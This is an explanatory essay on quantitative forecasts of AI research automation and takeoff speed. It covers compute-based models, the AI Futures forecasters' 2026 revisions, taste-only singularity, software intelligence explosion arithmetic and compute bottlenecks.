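Older models use the human brain as a guide to estimate how much compute it would take to train an AI that can do everything people can, so they don't rely on the time horizon or uplift. Ajeya Cotra took this approach in 2020 and got a median of 2050. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous) added the effect of AI on its own development.

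Davidson's model divides AI software and hardware research into many tasks. Two main inputs are the effective compute AI needs to do all the tasks and the gap between that amount and what it needs to do 20% of them. As effective compute grows across this gap, AI takes over more tasks. The added AI labour and compute for experiments then improve the software. The AI Futures Model has the same kind of loop, with similar diminishing returns.

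Suppose the gap is four orders of magnitude and effective compute grows thirteenfold a year (both numbers are invented). Crossing the gap then takes 3.6 years. If automation doubles the number of orders of magnitude gained per year for the second half of the gap, the crossing takes 2.7 years. Progress accelerates even though the calculation contains no time horizon.

GATE applies a similar loop to the whole economy. Investment in AI hardware and research increases automation, which raises output and funds more investment. Epoch AI (2026) reports that the model can produce explosive growth, with more than a fifth of annual output reinvested in AI.

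With Davidson's original settings, the Full Takeoff Model predicted human-level AI in 2040. The AI Futures forecasters later reported that the model's median moved to the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data, which showed faster progress in compute and algorithms than Davidson had expected. They reported a date of 2034 for GATE with its median inputs. These dates are for AI that can do all the relevant work, a more demanding milestone than the automated coder, so they are compatible with automated coding around 2030.

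The compute-based forecasts deserve less weight than their closeness to the other forecasts suggests. Epoch has said that GATE's equations and parameters still need fine-tuning, and the model needs calibrating to real-world data, before it can make realistic predictions. Comparisons with the brain also leave the compute requirement very uncertain. But different people built these models from different evidence, so they are a better check on the AI Futures dates than a second method within the AI Futures model. They also show that a detailed forecast can include accelerating progress, and reach dates in the early 2030s, without assuming that time horizons grow super-exponentially.

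### The November revision

On 10 November 2026, the AI Futures forecasters revised their dates again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). They all expected a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They now define this as an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Lifland's median had been about 2030, and in August Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of arrival before 2029.

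The main reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic. If progress has risen to 1.9 times its old pace and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then AI is speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. In the August model, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the chance of a speedup that large by November was less than 4%.

A 1.7x pace of overall progress requires much more than a 1.7x gain in labour productivity. Kwa cites a rough formula from Greenblatt in which speeding up researchers by a factor of L speeds up research by L^0.55, because research also depends on compute. If this applies to progress as a whole, researchers must be working 2.6 times as fast. If it applies only to software, and software supplies half of progress, they must be working 4.9 times as fast. Greenblatt's 1.7x would be below both figures, and the Anthropic staff's 4x would fall between them. thezvi reports that Greenblatt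 had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

The forecasters then tried several new extrapolations.

| What they extrapolated | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI's research taste, at the recent rate of improvement | July or September 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research work at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Growth in research uplift per point of the capability index | July or December 2027 |
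| Staff reports of labour uplift, growing exponentially | mid-2028 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7x pace in November | February 2027 |

The first four forecasts in the table don't use the time horizon, so the 2027 forecast no longer depends on the time horizon growing super-exponentially. But the third assumes that each index point increases uplift by a larger proportion than the one before, so uplift grows super-exponentially with the index. The exponential extrapolation of labour uplift gives the latest date in the table. The last forecast is the least reliable, because it relies on a small minority of runs from a model that had just made a poor prediction. Keeping only those runs that also matched a pace of 1.2x in May made its date later.

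These methods overlap even more than the August ones did because they depend heavily on one company's progress and reports from its staff. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi thought the forecasters had moved in the right direction but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Naam rejects the forecasts more broadly, citing records of real work at Google as well as OpenAI.

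METR's estimate also depends on how it rates the difficulty of test questions. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that other assumptions gave a pace 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one. If the pace were 1.1 times the old one and AI were responsible for 80% of the increase, AI would be speeding up progress by only 8%. That is less than the roughly 20% that Todd calculated in the spring from Greenblatt's estimate, and it would give the forecasters no reason to move their August dates earlier.

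## Does a fast takeoff after full automation need a singularity?

A takeoff can be fast without a singularity. In several models, progress becomes at least twice as fast once AI does all AI research, even if each improvement takes longer than the last. A singularity would make the takeoff even faster and keep it going longer.

This singularity would come from research feedback, which accelerates by itself only if AI's research ability improves faster than software improvements get harder to find. In the AI Futures Model, the time horizon helps determine when the automated coder arrives, but it doesn't directly affect what happens afterwards.

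### Research taste after the automated coder

In the AI Futures Model, the automated coder is followed by a stage that ends with a superhuman AI researcher, whose research taste matches the best human researcher's. People then have nothing left to contribute to AI research. In the final stage, AIs keep improving themselves, first surpassing top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks and then reaching superintelligence. The model converts research ability into these general abilities only very roughly.

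During takeoff, scarce compute for experiments limits the gains from better coding, but better research taste lets a company learn more from each experiment. The forecasters therefore ask whether improvements in taste alone could sustain the acceleration, with no further help from coding or extra compute. They call this a taste-only singularity.

Suppose better taste makes research effort proportional to S^τ, where S is software efficiency. As before, β measures how fast improvements get harder to find. Growth then accelerates if τ exceeds β, and each doubling of the AI R&D speedup takes

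b = 2^(β/τ − 1)

times as long as the last. If τ equals β, b is 1 and every doubling takes the same time.

With Lifland's median inputs from December 2025, b was 1.2, so each doubling took 20% longer than the last and there was no taste-only singularity. In the takeoff model for AI 2027, b was about 0.7. The table shows how much this difference matters, assuming for illustration that the first doubling takes two months.

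| Each doubling compared with the last | Speedup grows 16-fold | Speedup grows about 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 20% longer (b = 1.2) | 10.7 months | 51.9 months |
| the same (b = 1) | 8 months | 20 months |
| 30% shorter (b = 0.7) | 5.1 months | 6.5 months |

Even when doublings lengthen, the speedup grows sixteenfold within a year. The three cases differ far more over the next six doublings.

The forecasters were very unsure of b. It was below 1 in 38% of their simulations, and 17% of simulations accelerated at least as strongly as the AI 2027 model. Among simulations in which the superhuman coder arrived in 2027, 35% accelerated more strongly than that model. The same inputs tend to produce both early automation and a fast takeoff, and the forecasters assumed that fast progress in coding goes with fast progress in taste. Kokotajlo wasn't sure that early automation goes with a faster takeoff.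 If automation comes late, companies will have more compute by then, which could make the takeoff extremely fast.

Superintelligence arrived within a year of the automated coder in 26% of runs with Lifland's inputs, and within three years in 43%. Since only 38% of runs had a taste-only singularity, at least 5% of runs reached superintelligence within three years without one. The true share is higher if some runs with a singularity took longer than three years. Growth in compute and further gains from coding can lead to superintelligence even when taste alone would not. In other runs, progress slows and superintelligence arrives only after much more compute is available.

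Ryan Greenblatt examined a model run that narrowly missed a self-sustaining acceleration. In the year after full automation, AI's speedup of software research rose from 24-fold to 270-fold, and the AI surpassed top human experts at nearly everything. Despite this speedup, the year brought only a little over two years' worth of progress at the old pace, because the remaining problems had become so much harder.

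### What changed in August 2026

When the forecasters set their December inputs, nobody had measured how quickly AI's research taste was improving, so they estimated it from how fast AIs had passed through the human range on other measures. By August they had seen preliminary results from a test of research taste that P-Zero Research was developing. According to AI Futures Project, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans on the test's tasks, all of which have checkable results.

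In response, Lifland raised the rate at which taste improves from 2.1 to 2.3 on the model's scale, and the value of the best researcher's taste from 3.7 to 4 times the median researcher's. In the model, τ is proportional to the first number multiplied by the logarithm of the second. The table uses this relationship to estimate b for each forecaster, assuming everything else stays as it was in Lifland's December median case.

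| Inputs | Rate of taste improvement | Best taste relative to median | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, before the change | 2.1 | 3.7 | 1.20 |
| Lifland, August | 2.3 | 4 | 1.06 |
| Halstead, August | 2.69 | 4.35 | 0.92 |
| Kokotajlo, August | 3 | about 4 | 0.89 |

On this rough calculation, Halstead's and Kokotajlo's medians give a taste-only singularity, and Lifland's falls just short. Raising his rate of improvement from 2.3 to 2.6 would produce one. Whether the model has a singularity therefore depends on small differences in a quantity that researchers had barely begun to measure.

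The August version of the model also simulates the training of the company's leading AI. A better training method doesn't make AI more capable until the company has trained a model with it. This delay matters most when doublings are getting shorter. In the earlier illustration with b at 0.7, the fifth doubling would take about two weeks, less time than a large training run might need. AI Futures Project reports that adding the training simulation made takeoff somewhat slower with both Kokotajlo's and Lifland's inputs and reduced the chance of a very fast takeoff.

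The forecasters then adjusted the results for things the model leaves out. Lifland shortened his takeoff forecast because AI could also automate chip design, chip production and the wider economy. Halstead capped the length of many of his slower takeoffs for the same reason, but he also gave a 25% chance that some unmodelled step in AI research would make takeoff last at least six months.

### A software explosion on fixed compute

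In a 2025 paper, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden modelled the feedback loop more simply, without separating taste from coding. They assumed that compute stays constant after full automation, so all progress comes from software. If the loop accelerates under these conditions, they call the result a software intelligence explosion.

Davidson and Houlden's simulation starts when AI can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies that think 30 times as fast, effectively making the research workforce 900 times as large. They assumed that software would then improve 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. They chose a median below the 10 to 28 times suggested by researchers' survey answers, partly because earlier AIs would already have made the easiest improvements.

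After that initial jump, the pace depends on r, the returns to software research. Forethought, a research organisation, defines r so that if research inputs grow by g% a year, output grows by r × g%. If r is 1.2, each doubling of the total research labour done so far produces 1.2 doublings of software efficiency. The AI workforce grows in proportion to software efficiency, so progress accelerates when r is above 1 and slows when it is below.

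Davidson and Houlden began with data on computer vision, where training efficiency had doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of the researcher population. After several adjustments, they used a log-uniform distribution for r from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. This distribution gives a 58% chance that progress accelerates at first.

Software progress can't accelerate forever, because no software could make a pocket calculator perform like an expert. Davidson and Houlden guessed that the first fully automated research systems would need 100 to a million times as much training compute as a person uses in a lifetime of learning. They thought human learning could be made 10,000 to 10 billion times more efficient. Together, these guesses leave room for 6 to 16 orders of magnitude of software improvement. In the model, r falls with each doubling of software efficiency and reaches zero at the limit.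 With median inputs, r drops below 1 after software efficiency has risen about 70-fold, and progress slows from then on.

The table gives the probability that software alone would produce a given amount of progress in a short time. A year of progress is the amount made in one year at the recent overall pace, when compute and software each contributed half of it.

| Amount of progress | Within one year | Within four months |
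|---|---|---|
| at least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| at least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

Davidson and Houlden described their work as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and warned readers not to trust the exact numbers. They thought progress could easily average three times the recent pace for a year, and possibly ten times. They ruled out thirty times unless there was a major change in how AI works. They put the chance of an explosion faster than AI 2027's median takeoff at about 20%.

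Davidson and Houlden cite Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who doubt that an explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude of software progress. Davidson and Houlden reply that returns are probably high enough, and the limits far enough away, for it to last at least several orders of magnitude. But their model, like Kwa's, uses the Cobb-Douglas form, which lets extra research labour make up for scarce compute. If experiments needed compute in fixed proportion to labour, the explosion could end early however distant the limits were.

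Erdil and Barnett also argue, in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, that AI will create most of its economic value by doing ordinary jobs. One of their reasons is that R&D has contributed only about a fifth of past growth in labour productivity. Their claim could be right even if AI software improved explosively, since most of the economic benefit could still come from outside AI research.

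### Fast progress when r is below 1

The initial jump can produce years of progress even if the feedback is too weak to sustain it. Suppose software starts at 8 times its old pace and compute stays fixed. Using Davidson and Houlden's median for diminishing returns to parallel labour (0.3) and ignoring the limits on software, the pace after software efficiency has multiplied by S is

8 × S^(−0.3(1/r − 1)).

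When r is 1, the exponent is zero and the pace stays at 8. The table shows the first year for several values of r. Without automation, software would supply half a year of progress.

| r | Progress in the first year | Pace of software progress at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.6 years | 1.6 times the old pace |
| 0.7 | 2.6 years | 3.7 times |
| 1 | 4.0 years | 8 times |
| 1.2 | 5.4 years | 14.8 times |

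With r at 0.7, the loop is too weak for an explosion, but the first year still brings 2.6 years of progress. The second brings 1.5 and the third about 1. Progress is fast at first because a workforce 900 times larger has started on problems that a human workforce would have taken years to reach. The problems get harder as it works through them, but the added difficulty takes time to cancel out such a large jump in labour.

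Greenblatt made this point in a 2026 note on the Alignment Forum. He set r to 0.7 in Davidson and Houlden's model, used his own estimates for the other inputs, and got about 3.5 years of progress in the first year, assuming no growth in compute. To match that in the simplified calculation above, software progress would have to start at about 12 times its old pace.

The 3.5-year figure probably overstates the jump, because the model goes straight from no automation to full automation. Greenblatt acknowledged that AIs from a few months earlier would already have sped up research and used up some of the easier improvements. When he measured the jump from the AIs of eight months earlier, his estimate of the first year's progress fell to about 2.5 years.

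The size of the initial jump is a guess. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland approach it by imagining an AI company with far fewer researchers and much less time than today's companies, but the same total compute. They argue that anyone who expects that company to make much less progress should expect a company with a huge number of automated researchers to make much more. The argument is weaker if compute is already scarce, because adding ten times as many researchers might only make them wait longer for chips, even if removing nine-tenths of them could leave many chips idle.

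A reader of Greenblatt's note also objected that today's language models reason quickly but gain deep new skills mainly when a company trains the next version. AI could therefore do all AI research and still make slow progress on problems that require learning something new at each step. Greenblatt replied that this sounded like AI that automates perhaps 98% of the research, since finding better ways to learn is part of the job. The reader insisted that the research would be fully automated but slow. If the reader is right, the large initial jump that Greenblatt's result depends on would not occur for the hardest research.

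Growing compute can make part of the speedup last. Davidson, in *Speed-up calculator*, credits Greenblatt with the observation that automation speeds up progress without an explosion, and estimates the lasting effect. Before automation, the research workforce grows mainly through hiring. Afterwards, new chips can run more AI researchers and train better ones, so the workforce grows faster. Each unit of software progress also brings r more units by improving the researchers, then r² more, and so on. When r is below 1, these add up to

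1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r).

An r of 0.5 therefore doubles the pace for as long as compute keeps growing at the same rate. Using quick best guesses for all the inputs, Davidson estimated that software progress would be 3.3 times as fast as before automation and overall progress 2.1 times as fast. Greenblatt's burst, by contrast, needs no compute growth but fades. The lasting speedup may be smaller than Davidson estimated, because compute may be growing much more slowly by the time AI automates research.

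### Is today's feedback strong enough?

The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) disagree in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, because diminishing returns or a shortage of some input could stop self-improvement from accelerating. They define self-sustaining acceleration as AI progress that speeds up without any growth in staff, compute or other outside inputs, and ask when it would occur.

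In their model, it happens when

(return to research) × (research effort gained from capability) × (capability gained from software) > 1.

Each term is an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. To estimate the return to research, Cunningham and colleagues divided the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. Software efficiency and research inputs had both been roughly tripling each year, which gives a return of 1. For the last term, they used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has risen about 15 points for each tenfold increase in training compute. That is an elasticity of 6.5 on their capability scale.

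The product then exceeds 1 if each extra index point raises research productivity by more than about 15%. To see how close AI was to that threshold, they took the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported with Claude Mythos Preview and spread it over 16 index points, which gives a compound gain of about 9% a point (1.09^16 ≈ 4). They concluded that feedback was not yet self-sustaining but was probably getting stronger.

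Even 9% is probably too high an average. The fourfold figure is likely an overestimate, and it measures the uplift to people's work, which is only one input to research. Kwa's estimate of a 2.5-fold uplift would give 6% per point, and Greenblatt's 1.7-fold would give 3%. The calculation also combines a survey about Mythos Preview with the index score of a different model, Claude Opus 4.8. But an average since early 2025 would not show a recent rise in the gain per point.

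The 15% threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that software efficiency grows 3-fold to 10-fold a year, though these estimates cover different parts of the training process. The table shows how the threshold changes if research inputs still triple.

| Yearly growth in software efficiency | Productivity gain needed per index point |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 13% |
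| 5-fold (Kwa's assumption) | 11% |
| 10-fold | 7% |

With tenfold growth, a gain of 9% per point would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. Faster growth in research inputs, which may be happening, would push the threshold back up. Cunningham and colleagues note that the share of OpenAI's research compute devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months, but they left this out because they didn't know how much of total research spending it represented. In a separate note, Whitfill and Cunningham, who co-wrote the paper with others, call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

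METR's October assessment of Anthropic doesn't settle the matter either. If AI makes overall progress 1.7 times as fast and software supplies half of progress, software must be improving 2.4 times as fast. By the formula in Davidson's calculator, feedback with a strength of 0.58 would eventually produce that speedup, which is well below 1 and close to the 0.56 implied by a gain of 9% a point. But stronger feedback that hadn't yet had its full effect could produce the same speedup, so a single measurement can't show whether feedback has passed the threshold of 1.

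### How compute could stop the loop

The strength of feedback may also change during a takeoff. AI may be very good at improving some parts of training and little help with others, which would produce what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose two necessary processes each use half of a training run's compute. If AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, the run needs 55% as much compute as before. Even if that process needed no compute at all, the run would still need 50%. Progress would then stall until AI could improve the other process.

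Shortages of human judgement, data or compute could weaken the loop too. An attempt to measure how well research labour can replace experiment compute was inconclusive, according to Cunningham and colleagues. They suggest that AI companies run experiments that give teams different amounts of labour and compute, or at least ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

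New algorithms may also need more training compute before they are useful. The paper cites research by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that found algorithmic progress was faster for large training runs, at about 2.5-fold a year, than for small ones, at about 1.5-fold. Most takeoff models, however, treat a tenfold software gain as equivalent to having ten times as many chips.

An appendix to Cunningham and colleagues' paper compares the usual formula, C = A × T, with an extreme alternative:

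C = min(A, T) × T.

Here C is capability, A is algorithm quality and T is training compute. Suppose A and T both start at 100, so that C is 10,000 under either formula. If automated researchers then improve the algorithms a thousandfold with no new chips, C rises to 10 million under the usual formula. Under the alternative, C stays at 10,000 because there is too little compute to use the better algorithms. If the company later gets ten times the compute, C rises a hundredfold under the alternative, compared with tenfold under the usual formula.

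A limit this strict would prevent both a software explosion and the fading burst that Greenblatt describes, since both rely on software improving AI while compute stays fixed. Real algorithms presumably fall between the two formulas. The closer they are to the alternative, the more the speed of a takeoff depends on how quickly companies can add chips.

More capable AI could help pay for those chips. Cunningham and colleagues add an investment loop like the one in Epoch's GATE model, though theirs can also run through a single company's revenue. Together with software feedback, this loop could sustain an acceleration that software alone could not. The acceleration would be slower than a software explosion because companies would have to sell AI services, raise money and build data centres before the new compute could speed up research.
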